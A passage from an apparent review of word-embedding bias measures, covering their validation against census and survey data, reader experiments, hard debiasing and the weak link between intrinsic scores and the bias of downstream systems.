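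Comparing decades also requires a given score to mean the same thing in each. Garg and colleagues fitted a single line to all the decades together and got an r² of 0.236. Adding a separate term for each decade raised it only to 0.298. They concluded that a given score corresponds to about the same percentage of women whatever the decade. This is reasonable for averages over many occupations but of little help with any particular one. At an r² of 0.236, predicting an occupation's share of women from its score gives errors only about 13 per cent smaller than always guessing the average share.

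### Stereotypes beyond the job figures

Newspaper articles can link nursing with women more strongly than the number of female nurses would justify. To test whether the scores reflect this excess, Garg and colleagues used ratings collected by Bolukbasi and colleagues. American online workers had judged whether people stereotypically associate each occupation with men or with women. The scores had an r² of 0.655 with these ratings and 0.452 with women's actual share of the same occupations.

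In the preprint, Garg and colleagues also used the human ratings and the job shares as predictors in one regression. The ratings remained strongly related to the scores and the job shares did not, which is good evidence that the score measures beliefs about occupations more closely than it measures who works in them. However, the two predictors are highly correlated, and in such cases a regression can attribute most of their shared association with the scores to whichever has less measurement error.

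The published version instead removes the part of the scores and ratings that job shares can predict, and reports a correlation of 0.811 between the remainders, up from 0.65 in the preprint. The new figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If all of them come from the same occupations, the correlation between the ratings and the job shares must be either 0.38, which seems too low, or 0.96, which seems too high. The preprint's figures imply a more plausible 0.79. The conclusion probably still holds, but the preprint's numbers are safer to quote for this test.

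For personality traits, Garg and colleagues compared the scores of 230 adjectives, such as "headstrong" and "fickle", with ratings from studies in 1977 and 1990. Both relationships were significant but weak, and they describe the match as noisy. Zhang and colleagues also had poor results with stereotyped traits. In both periods, Garg and colleagues' regression again placed adjectives with a neutral rating on the male side.

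Garg and colleagues warn against reading much into the rank of a single word. "Hysterical" was among the five most female adjectives of 1920 but was not in the top hundred by 1990, which fits its history as a catch-all diagnosis for women. Yet in the Google News vectors it is still more female than "emotional", which had become one of the ten most female adjectives in the 1990 vectors.

### Weaker results for ethnic groups

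The score tracked job shares less closely for ethnicity. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic surnames, clearly better than chance, and 0.065 for Asian surnames, with a *p*-value of 0.041. The values for Asian surnames imply about 65 occupations, and with so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.47. The ten occupations closest to Asian surnames include "professor", "physicist" and "chemist", which match a familiar stereotype, but ten words are much weaker evidence than a correlation over all the occupations.

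Garg and colleagues left "smith" out of the regressions because it is a common surname as well as an occupation, and "conductor" because it can mean someone who works on a train or someone who leads an orchestra. Since White Americans are the majority in most occupations, a score of zero between White and Asian surnames does not correspond to equal numbers of workers, and Garg and colleagues chose not to interpret the zero point.

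They also checked scores against surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton undergraduates picked the traits they thought typical of various nationalities. Only Chinese surnames had enough data for the comparison. Traits picked by more students tended to score closer to those surnames, and changes in a trait's popularity between 1933 and 1969 tended to match changes in its score. The second correlation is higher, at 0.69, but its *p*-value of 0.014 suggests that it is based on only about a dozen traits.

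In vectors trained on each year of the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were closer to words such as "terror" and "bomb" than words for Christianity were. The gap grew after the bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993 and again after 11 September 2001. There is no census to check this against, but the newspaper certainly wrote more about terrorism in those periods, so the vectors seem to reflect the text accurately. Surveys would be needed to find out whether its readers came to fear Muslims more.

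### Why some measures fail to follow employment

Bommasani and Liang ran several published measures through the same two employment tests. The first took the average score of 104 professions in vectors for each decade of the twentieth century and compared the ten averages with bias in the labour statistics of those decades. The second compared the scores of the individual professions in modern vectors with the 2010 census. These are the Spearman correlations for gender:

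| Measure | Averages by decade | Professions, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, with cosines | 0.758 | 0.633 |
| Garg and colleagues, with distances | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| Caliskan and colleagues | 0.709 | 0.505 |
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 0.261 | 0.047 |
| RIPA | 0.261 | 0.065 |
| mean average cosine (MAC) | −0.648 | 0.193 |
| Bommasani and Liang | 0.830 | 0.420 |

In these results, both versions of Garg and colleagues' measure did better on individual professions than the rest, including Bommasani and Liang's own. That last measure may have done worse here because it divides the difference between a word's two cosines by their sum, so a word with cosines of 0.02 and 0.01 counts as more biased than one with 0.30 and 0.20.

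The two studies conflict on the trend over time. Garg and colleagues found that their distance-based scores, averaged over occupations, closely followed women's growing share of the jobs. Bommasani and Liang found almost no relation with the same formula, but a strong one with its cosine version. This difference also seems at first to contradict the near-perfect correlations between distance and cosine scores within a single embedding.

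A possible explanation is the constant in relative norm distance, |b̂|² − |â|², which hardly affects the ranking of occupations within one decade but can differ between decades. Suppose that every occupation has a mean-cosine difference of −0.02 in two successive decades, and that the female words become slightly more scattered, so that |â|² falls by 0.04. The cosine score stays the same, but the male lean disappears entirely from the distance score. Garg and colleagues first scale the vectors to length one. If Bommasani and Liang did not, vector length could have a similar effect. Either way, cosines are safer for tracking an average over time.

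Bommasani and Liang point out that the successful measures all average vectors or scores, while the measures of Bolukbasi and colleagues and of Ethayarajh and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the gender direction. RIPA's poor results are more likely due to the principal component than to its use of vector lengths, since Du and colleagues found that RIPA ranked words much as the mean-cosine difference did when both used a single base pair. The direction of a component is also arbitrary, so a program may return one that points from men to women for one decade and from women to men for the next. Direct Bias is further limited because it ignores signs.

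MAC had a correlation of −0.648 with the gender trend and −0.903 with the trend for race, which Bommasani and Liang measured with White, Hispanic and Asian groups. They attribute the failure to its formula, which adds a word's similarities to the two groups when it should subtract one from the other. But a measure that cannot distinguish women from men should have a correlation near zero with their employment. The correlation for race probably reached −0.903 because each series moved steadily in one direction over the century, and any two series that do so will correlate strongly. If MAC had drifted the other way, it would have been the best measure in the test. The same doubt applies to the high positive correlations over time, including the close match that Garg and colleagues show for their own nine decades, so the comparisons across occupations within a decade are much better evidence.

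### Implicit associations in other languages

Lewis and Lupyan compared the score with results from more than 650,000 people in many countries who had taken a version of the Implicit Association Test that pairs men and women with career and family. They measured the same association in word vectors for 25 languages. The association in a language strongly predicted the average test result of the people who spoke it. It was also related to how much the language marks gender in the names of occupations, as English does with "waiter" and "waitress".

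The comparison rests on 25 languages, however many people took the test, and related languages are not fully independent cases. The correlation also does not establish cause. People may absorb stereotypes from the language around them, or they may write what they already think. Lewis and Lupyan claim only that their results are consistent with language influencing people.

*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* (2023) extended this approach to many more languages, using ready-made FastText vectors for 82 Wikipedia corpora and 75 corpora of web text. Its word lists, translated from those of the Implicit Association Test, covered career and family, mathematics and the liberal arts, and science and the arts. The stereotypes were stronger where countries were richer and more individualistic, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the score fell as countries grew richer and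 more women entered paid work. Such comparisons need to control for the amount of text, because rich countries tend to have larger Wikipedias. Vectors trained on little text are noisier, which usually weakens any association they contain.

Vectors and implicit tests can also agree because both pick up something that neither was meant to measure. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study by Kurdi and colleagues of 20 social groups, such as professionals, Muslims and the unemployed, in vectors trained on 600 billion words of online text. An influential theory of stereotypes predicts that people see groups as warm or as competent, but seldom as both. But in the vectors, groups close to "friendly" were also close to "smart", and implicit tests gave the same result. Durrheim and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that embeddings capture implicit cultural associations. Both methods may instead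 have mainly registered whether a group has good or bad associations in general, since "friendly" and "smart" are both words of praise.

### Eighteen Japanese occupations

Census checks are harder outside the countries and periods with the best records, as in Sakai and colleagues' study of twentieth-century Japan. Only 18 occupations, among them doctor, carpenter, stationmaster and geisha, appeared in all 100 of their yearly embeddings and had at least one entry in the national census. The census takes place every five years, has figures by sex only from 1940, and lacks them for 1985, 1990 and 1995, so no occupation had more than nine data points.

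Sakai and colleagues pooled all occupations and years and found a correlation of 0.364 between an occupation's mean-cosine difference and the percentage of women in it. This is about as high as the lowest correlation Garg and colleagues found for any decade. It was statistically significant, but the test treats each combination of occupation and year as independent, and the figures for carpenters in 1955 and 1960, for example, are hardly that. Geisha, which has a high female score and an almost entirely female workforce, may also account for much of the correlation.

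Sakai and colleagues wanted to test whether *changes* in the scores correspond to the make-up of the workforce. A pooled correlation cannot show this, because it can come entirely from lasting differences between occupations. If the scores and workforces for carpenters and geisha never changed, the correlation would still be high. The more relevant test follows each occupation separately, and none of those 18 correlations was significant. However, each was based on at most nine points, so the tests had little chance of detecting a relationship, and their results are not evidence against the score either.

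The wider trends are similarly hard to attribute. Words for work and politics became more male before 1945, but women were not necessarily leaving workplaces or public life. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the authorities suppressed feminist writing while publishers printed more nationalist and military material, full of words such as "imperial decree" that belonged to male institutions. If so, the score correctly measured a change in what Japan published. For the postwar period, they cannot separate the effect of legal reforms from that of women's growing employment or a more general change in how people wrote.

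The amount of text may also affect the scores. Sakai and colleagues judged the quality of each year's vectors by comparing cosines with human ratings of word similarity. Quality rose and fell with the size of the corpus, which shrinks from about 1970 because of copyright. Noisier vectors tend to bring scores closer to zero, which would look like progress towards equality for words with a male lean. However, Sakai and colleagues found no significant loss of quality before 1999, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole postwar trend.

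### What German readers noticed

*Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* tested whether readers notice the associations that a score detects, which a census cannot show. Its German news corpus contains 697,913 articles, too many for participants to read, so they read small sets of sentences built for the experiment, with known scores.

In an earlier study of this collection, Müller and colleagues (2023) measured whether newspapers associated ethnic and religious groups with fear or with admiration. They used the normalised single-word score of Caliskan and colleagues, which divides the difference in mean cosines by the standard deviation of the cosines. The experimenters chose Italians because their portrayal in the collection was fairly balanced, so it would contain sentences of both kinds and readers would find either believable.

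The researchers looked for indirect associations, each made up of two sentences from different places in the collection. One sentence mentions an Italian together with a context word, and the other links that context word to an emotion. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor and the other an actor's "admirable" performance. In another pair, an Italian politician might complain about an escalation, while a mayor in the second sentence fears an escalation of violence. The researchers assembled 347 pairs for admiration, 347 for fear, and 347 for a control set without words for either emotion. There were too few fearful sentences about Italians, so they took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

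To score each set, they deleted every mention of Italians from the collection, added the set, and trained new GloVe vectors on the result. They repeated the training 100 times per set because a word with about 300 occurrences gets an unstable vector. The median score was positive for the admiration set and negative for the fear set. The control set's median fell between them, closer to admiration, and its scores partly overlapped with the admiration set's. Because the experimenters knew what they had added, this step checks the score against the text, and the score moved in the right direction.

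Next, 1,937 members of a German survey panel each read 50 sentences from one of the three sets. They rated on seven-point scales how positively the sentences portrayed Italians and how much admiration and fear they expressed towards them. Which set people read explained about 20 per cent of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21 per cent for admiration and 16 per cent for fear. The experimenters had registered their hypotheses in advance and planned for an effect of only 2 per cent. As in the vector results, the control sentences were closer to the admiration sentences than to the fear sentences in readers' ratings, especially on positivity.

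Contrary to one prediction, the admiration sentences did not make Italians seem less frightening than the control sentences did, although the fear sentences did make them seem less admirable. The experimenters conclude that fear and admiration may not be true opposites, and question Müller and colleagues' choice to put them at two ends of one scale. This is a problem for any score based on subtraction, because a word that moves away from fear automatically scores closer to admiration, whether or not readers see it that way. The experimenters also registered a hypothesis about the effects participants would expect the sentences to have, but report the results only in the online appendix.

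The effects are large, but the design leaves some doubt about what caused them. Half of the sentences in the fear set contained an explicit word for fear, applied to something other than Italians. Readers may have combined the two halves of each association, as the theory of indirect association requires, or they may just have noticed that Italians kept appearing in gloomy news. A stricter control group would have read the same fearful sentences mixed with neutral ones about Italians.

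The result covers only one nationality and three levels of the score, so it supports the order of the scores but not their spacing. A score twice as high may not give readers twice as strong an impression. The participants were much better educated than the general German population, and the experimenters acknowledge that Italian immigrants might read the same sentences differently. They regard the study as a first step and think every new application needs its own validation. That would take a lot of computing time, since their main calculation took seven days and the checks with other settings took about five weeks on a university computing cluster.

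### Whether correlation is enough

*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating a geometric quantity as a measure of a social concept simply because it is convenient and has a suitable name. Its examples include work by Bolukbasi, Caliskan, Garg, Kozlowski and their colleagues, although Garg and colleagues, at least, compared their scores with much outside evidence.

They argue on theoretical grounds that training cannot separate the concept a researcher cares about from everything else in a text, such as topic, style and length. Suppose that gender and topic were two independent hidden factors, both with normal distributions of the same width. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees would produce two new factors, each an equal mixture of gender and topic, that fit the text exactly as well. A program would have no basis in the text alone for choosing one pair of axes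 over the other.

This is a real obstacle for anyone who hopes to find gender on one axis of an embedding, but it has less force against the mean-cosine difference. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every cosine unchanged, and the researcher does not wait for training to find the gender axis, because words such as "she" and "he" define it. A second argument in the paper applies more directly. If every vector consists of a part *c* for the concept and a separate part *z* for everything else, then with one context word per group and vectors of length one, the score is

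x · (a − b) = c_x · (c_a − c_b) + z_x · (z_a − z_b).

The last term appears because the context words differ in more than the concept, and it remains whether the score uses cosine or distance. Dividing by length causes a smaller problem. If two words have the same gender component, the one with more unrelated content has a longer vector, so its score is closer to zero.

According to the paper, even a correlation of 0.7 can come entirely from a third factor. For instance, a program for detecting toxic language may agree with human raters because both wrongly object to African-American dialect. The correlation between scores and women's jobs is about this size, at 0.71. A third factor is unlikely to explain all of it, since the link appears in several sets of vectors and with both jobs and ratings. But in the tweets that van Loon and colleagues studied, the frequency of names accounted for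 most of the apparent link with racial attitudes.

*The Proxy Presumption* asks researchers to publish a "Validity Card" that reports at least two tests. The first checks reliability by repeating the measurement with slightly different but equally defensible settings. The second checks whether the score is distinct from nuisance factors. For occupations, a researcher could first see how well word frequency and number of senses predict the bias score, and then whether adding the score to those two factors improves a prediction of human ratings. Where possible, the card should also report whether the score agrees with an independent measure of the same concept, how well it separates clear cases, and how it relates to later outcomes.

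A worked example in the paper shows that the second test can be hard to interpret. The example measures gratitude in online comments with a score computed from sentence vectors. The comments' topics, as summarised from the words in them, predicted 78 per cent of the variation in the score, while length and style predicted about 2 per cent. By the paper's standard, so much overlap with topic is a warning sign. But people express gratitude by writing "thanks", so a summary of the words in a comment already contains much of what the score is supposed to detect. The same problem would arise with gender if a researcher treated family life as a nuisance topic, because removing it might also remove part of the stereotype.

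The paper also reviews 17 studies from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social concepts from text. Eleven gave solid evidence of reliability. One showed agreement with an independent measure, one predicted an outside outcome, and none fully ruled out nuisance factors. These judgements use a coarse scale of "yes", "partial" and "no", and were made without the independent second coder that the paper recommends for future work. The gratitude example covers only two of the tests, so the full set is untried.

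One proposed check, which takes very little work, is to compare the score with an outcome it should not predict. For occupations, this could be the number of letters in the word. Short words tend to be frequent, so if the gender score correlated nearly as strongly with word length as with women's share of the jobs, word frequency would be the first explanation to suspect.

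## Tests on debiased vectors and on the systems that use them

Researchers can use census or survey data to check whether a score describes a society or a text, but an auditor wants to know whether a search engine or hiring tool built on the vectors will treat people unequally. To study this, some researchers remove the bias direction from the vectors and see which measures change. Others raise and lower the bias of many sets of vectors and see whether the systems built on them change too.

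### How hard debiasing works

Bolukbasi and colleagues published a method for removing gender from an embedding, usually called hard debiasing. It first finds the bias direction *g*, the first principal component of ten gender pairs. Next it neutralises every word that ought to have no gender, by subtracting the word's component along *g* and scaling the result back to length one:

x′ = (x − (x · g) g) / |x − (x · g) g|.

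Finally, the method equalises listed pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It replaces the parts of the two vectors that lie outside *g* with their average, and gives the two vectors equal and opposite components along *g*. Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender. The researchers took 218 such words from dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 for the full vocabulary of three million words.

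The invented vectors used earlier for "nurse" show why equalising is necessary. If *g* is the vertical axis, neutralising moves "nurse" from (0.96, 0.28) to (1, 0). Its score with "she" and "he" falls from 0.336 to zero, but its score with "woman" at (0.6, 0.8) and "man" at (1, 0) goes from −0.160 to −0.400. Equalising then moves "woman" to (0.8, 0.6) and "man" to (0.8, −0.6), which brings the second score to zero as well.

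After equalising, the difference between the two words of a pair is parallel to *g*, and every neutral word is perpendicular to *g*. The product x · (a − b) is therefore zero for every neutral word x and equalised pair (a, b), and so is the mean-cosine difference, however many pairs are used. Each neutral word is also equally distant from both members of each pair, so relative norm distance is zero too. These zeros follow from the construction, so they are not evidence that the method has removed a stereotype.

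Bolukbasi and colleagues had other evidence. Crowdworkers judged 19 per cent of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before hard debiasing, and 6 per cent after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" went from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

### The clusters that remain

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that such methods mostly hide the bias. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by their original projection, leaving out listed gendered words, and had a program sort the debiased vectors into two clusters without telling it which words were which. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000. The third test correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours. They ran all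 three on hard-debiased vectors and on GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe that concentrates gender in one coordinate during training so that users can drop it:

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | after | GN-GloVe, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clusters that match original gender lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| correlation with neighbours, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
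| correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

So much survives because removing *g* barely changes the similarities between most words, so they keep their neighbours. Suppose two occupations have a cosine of 0.5 with each other and each has a cosine of 0.08 with *g*, the average size Bolukbasi and colleagues found for occupations. Removing *g* changes their similarity to (0.5 − 0.0064) / (1 − 0.0064), or 0.497. Even if both had a cosine of 0.3 with *g*, their similarity would fall only to 0.45.

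Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this "indirect bias". In the original vectors, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they calculated that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". After hard debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" joined "pitcher" among the words at the softball end, and "receptionist" ranked lower. Hard debiasing can therefore change a similarity that is mostly due to gender. Gonen and Goldberg complained that nobody had measured how much indirect bias remained across the vocabulary.

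The 92.5 per cent figure needs some caution, because a program could separate many of the test's most female and most male words by topic. The female list is full of words about clothing and bodies, such as "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the male list is full of words about sport, such as "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". Whether the program uses topic or gender matters less to an auditor, because a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from topics alone. Gonen and Goldberg raise this possibility, though they did not build such a classifier.

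### The same formula with other context words

The mean-cosine difference can detect some of the bias that remains after debiasing if the context groups contain words other than explicitly gendered ones such as "she". Dawkins (2021), in *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection*, scored adjectives stereotypically applied to women, such as "beautiful" and "hysterical", in GloVe vectors. With "she", "her", "woman" and their male counterparts as context groups, the average score was 0.069 before hard debiasing and zero afterwards, within rounding error. With female-dominated and male-dominated occupations as the context groups, the average fell only from 0.064 to 0.047.

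Gonen and Goldberg got a similar result from WEAT when they replaced words such as "girl" and "brother" with first names. All three standard gender comparisons remained significant after hard debiasing, although the one for science and the arts was only just significant (*p* = 0.047).

Ethayarajh and colleagues give a theoretical reason. Subtracting the bias direction is equivalent to training on a corpus that is unbiased *with respect to the words that define that direction*, at least for models such as skip-gram and GloVe under certain conditions. Such a corpus could still describe nurses and receptionists in much the same terms.

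### One component or many

In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (June 2026), Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi examined the effect of removing more and more directions. They found the principal components of difference vectors from gender pairs in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, then removed the first component, the first two, and so on. In a second experiment, they removed each component alone.

The first component accounted for about 48 per cent of the variance among the pairs, the first five for nearly 80 per cent and the first ten for over 93 per cent. In all three embeddings, removing the first component reduced Direct Bias to nearly zero, and removing any later component alone had almost no effect on it. WEAT fell more slowly as more components were removed, sometimes rose again, and changed differently in each embedding. No single component had a strong effect on it. Kresin and colleagues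 conclude that direct bias lies mostly in one direction, while the associations that WEAT measures are spread over many.

The Direct Bias half of that conclusion is partly true by definition. If they measured Direct Bias along the first component, removing that component had to reduce it to zero. The variance figures are more informative. If all the difference vectors are equally long, a 48 per cent share of the variance corresponds to an average cosine between them of a little below 0.5, close to what Zhang and colleagues found for ten pairs in the Google News vectors. So about half of the difference between "she" and "he" is specific to that pair or shared with only a few others.

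The WEAT result must also depend on the context words. If the WEAT groups had been the base pairs themselves, the difference between the group averages would have been close to the first component, and removing that component should have removed most of the association. The plots normalise every measure, so they show when WEAT changed but not how much association remained.

As more directions were removed, words moved steadily further from their original positions and kept fewer of their original neighbours, so a lower WEAT score after many removals may reflect general damage to the vectors. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports this suspicion with a comparison between a single targeted projection and 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method that repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender and removes the direction the classifier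 used. The single projection was about as effective at preventing linear classifiers from recovering gender. INLP gave better WEAT scores, but most of its effects came after a linear classifier could no longer recover gender, so the paper concluded that the extra rounds probably had not removed subtler bias.

Word frequency also complicates the choice of direction. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) sampled the sentences containing "boy" twice and retrained GloVe. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for "man" and "woman", and its angles to the other pairs' difference vectors shifted. Their method removes a component related to frequency before applying hard debiasing.

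### Four measures after debiasing

Fersini, Candelieri and Pastore (2023), in *On the Generalization of Projection-Based Gender Debiasing in Word Embedding*, applied WEAT, the classifier-based RNSB, the embedding coherence test and the bias analogy test before and after debiasing. The embedding coherence test ranks a list of words by similarity to the average male vector and to the average female vector, then correlates the two rankings, so a value of 1 means no detectable bias. The bias analogy test identifies which of four word pairs has a vector difference most nearly parallel to that of he–she. One pair is gendered by definition (gentleman–lady), one is a stereotype (doctor–nurse) and two are unrelated to gender (such as cat–dog).

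These are some of the results for hard debiasing:

| Measure | word2vec | FastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size, career and family | 0.35 → 0.03 | 0.38 → 0.03 | 0.41 → 0.01 |
| RNSB, career and family | 0.0059 → 0.0065 | 0.0026 → 0.0031 | 0.0075 → 0.0036 |
| coherence test, career words | 0.71 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.98 → 1.00 |
| analogy test, definitional pair chosen | 83% → 80% | 91% → 82% | 84% → 81% |
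| analogy test, stereotyped pair chosen | 13% → 12% | 7% → 6% | 12% → 8% |
| analogy test, unrelated pair chosen | 4% → 9% | 2% → 12% | 5% → 11% |

After debiasing, the career and family lists in word2vec and FastText show almost no bias on WEAT but slightly more than before on RNSB. The good results on the coherence test add little to the WEAT results. Once the method has equalised the gendered words, a neutral word has the same dot product with both group averages, so the two rankings have to match.

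Fersini and colleagues take the lower share of definitional pairs as a sign that bias persists. But stereotyped pairs also became less common in all three embeddings, and most of the lost answers went to pairs such as cat–dog, which looks more like damage to the vectors than remaining bias.

### Why the agreement breaks down

In ordinary vectors, a word that leans towards "she" usually also lies near other words that do. A projection, a count of neighbours and a trained classifier rank words in much the same order on these vectors, because each measures a different effect of the same pattern in the text. Hard debiasing removes only the component along *g*, so measures that use that direction alone fall to zero while the others change much less, as in the earlier three-dimensional example with six occupations.

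High correlations on unaltered vectors therefore don't predict what will happen after someone deliberately alters the vectors. They can still be good evidence for a historian, who has no reason to remove anything from the vectors. But a developer who has used one measure to decide what to remove needs a different measure to check whether the removal worked.

### A zero score and a less fair classifier

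Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested hard debiasing in a working system. They trained a neural network to identify people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies, using GloVe vectors as input. For each of 28 occupations they calculated the share of women and of men whom the network classified correctly, and averaged the gaps. They also measured how well a second classifier could recover a person's gender from the network's internal representation:

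| Input to the network | Accuracy | Gender gap | Gender recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary GloVe | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.86 |
| text with gendered words deleted | 0.804 | 0.070 | 0.68 |
| hard-debiased GloVe | 0.807 | 0.119 | 0.88 |
| strongly debiased GloVe | 0.817 | 0.069 | 0.66 |

Hard debiasing widened the gap by about 30 per cent. Prost and colleagues explain that around 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and that in ordinary vectors the small gender components of these words obscure the signal from "she" or "his". Hard debiasing removes the gender components of neutral words but keeps those of pronouns, so the network can infer a person's gender more easily. "Strong" debiasing removes them from the pronouns too, which makes "she" and "he" identical. The study covers one dataset and gives no error margins, but the measurements of recovered gender fit the explanation.

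The effect was more favourable in coreference resolution, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test uses sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and measures the gap in performance between sentences where the pronoun fits the stereotype and those where it does not. Wang and colleagues found that hard debiasing reduced the gap from 29.0 to 19.7 percentage points on these sentences, and from 15.2 to 2.3 on easier ones where the grammar shows which noun is meant. Removing the frequency component before hard debiasing reduced the gaps to 7.7 and 0.9. Neutral words score zero against equalised pairs in any hard-debiased embedding, so the same score accompanied a gap of 19.7 points on one set of sentences and 2.3 on the other.

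### Hundreds of trained systems

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran the most extensive test of whether scores predict downstream bias, reported in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and FastText vectors and varied their bias in two ways. They either dropped some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the text before training, or pulled chosen words together or pushed them apart afterwards, for example by increasing the distance between "she" and "housekeeper". They avoided methods like hard debiasing because these leave a word's neighbours in place.

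For each altered embedding, the researchers calculated the WEAT effect size, trained a system on the vectors, and measured the gaps in precision and recall between groups. The systems resolved coreference in English or detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The Spanish tests covered hatred of migrants as well as women. The researchers wrote new word lists for Spanish because translating the existing ones would have given misleading results, since nearly all the Spanish nouns for science and for art are grammatically feminine.

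No correlation between the vectors' bias scores and the bias of the systems that used them held across tasks, languages and algorithms. In coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with FastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, it was positive when the vectors were altered after training and negative when the text was altered beforehand. The Spanish results showed no consistent relation. With unaltered FastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, but with unaltered word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower.

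### Matching the word lists to the system

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the scores and the systems had mostly concerned different biases. One standard WEAT list compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about occupations. They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings of varying bias and took the word lists from the test data itself. For WinoBias, the targets were its own male and female jobs, and the context groups were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". They also added a comparison of tweets in White and African-American English. These are the ranges of Spearman correlations between WEAT and the gaps in the systems:

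| System and groups | Matched lists | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Coreference results changed greatly with both word2vec and FastText, but hate speech results barely changed. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference tests depend directly on which occupation a pronoun is tied to, much as WEAT does, whereas a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech.

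The two columns differ in more than the measurement. Katô and Miyao altered one series of embeddings using expanded versions of the matched lists, and the other using expanded versions of the standard lists. In the second series, they mostly moved words for subjects such as mathematics and for family life, which may have had little effect on how a system handles "physician" and "secretary". In the first, they moved the words that the test uses. The high correlations show that the score tracks the effect on the system when those words' associations are deliberately changed. They don't establish that the score could rank ready-made embeddings that differ in many other ways.

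A gap of about 0.1 in F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, remained even where WEAT was zero. One likely source is the text used to train the coreference system. When Dawkins added a gender-swapped copy of that text and left the GloVe vectors unaltered, the WinoBias gap fell from 29.0 to 8.0 points. Hard debiasing alone reduced it to 7.4, and the two methods together reduced it to 2.1. Measurements on the vectors could not have detected the part of the bias that came from the coreference system's training text.

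Dawkins also built a test without gendered words, with sentences such as "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful". The score that uses occupations as context groups seems well matched to it, since both concern the link between occupations and stereotyped adjectives:

| Vectors | Score against occupations | Gap in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.064 | 17.4 |
| hard-debiased | 0.047 | 14.3 |
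| GN-GloVe | 0.066 | 18.3 |
| RAN-GloVe, which pushes apart words linked by gender | 0.040 | 10.2 |
| INLP | 0.017 | 22.4 |

Four of the five embeddings rank in the same order by score and by gap. The fifth, INLP, has the lowest score but the largest gap, which brings the rank correlation to exactly zero. Five embeddings are a small sample, and the system also used contextual vectors that Dawkins did not alter. Still, matching the words is evidently not always enough to make the score and the gap agree.

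Results for language models are similarly mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases in pre-trained models can carry over to prompted tasks when the same kind of metric measures both, and suggested mismatched metrics as one possible reason for earlier null results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cautions that coreference and toxicity detection, the usual tasks in studies of static embeddings, differ greatly from the decisions people now hand to language models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) still treats measured associations and decisions separately, because a score can change while behaviour stays the same. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) points to another possible reason for weak correlations, since its tests separated artificial counterfactual examples perfectly but did only somewhat better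 than chance on realistic text.

### What to test for harm, and what to test for text

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise checking whether a system will do harm by measuring its errors for each group in the actual application, such as how often a hiring tool rejects qualified women compared with qualified men. A high bias score can suggest where to look first, especially if its word lists match the task, but the test is still needed when the score is low, given the results for the biographies.

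A historian judges the score by how well it describes the text. The gap in a coreference system depends on the system's design and its own training data as well as on the vectors, so a poor correlation with that gap doesn't show that the score misdescribes the text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues themselves say that measures such as WEAT remain good descriptive tools for computational social science and for examining bias in human texts. Their experiments did not test this use, so the case for it has to rest on the evidence from shuffled text, censuses and readers.

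The debiasing experiments are relevant to how a historian chooses words. A score built on pronouns would miss a pattern in which articles described nurses, receptionists and caregivers in the same condescending terms but used "she" no more often than "he". Scoring "beautiful" or "hysterical" against two lists of occupations, as Dawkins did, would be more likely to detect it.
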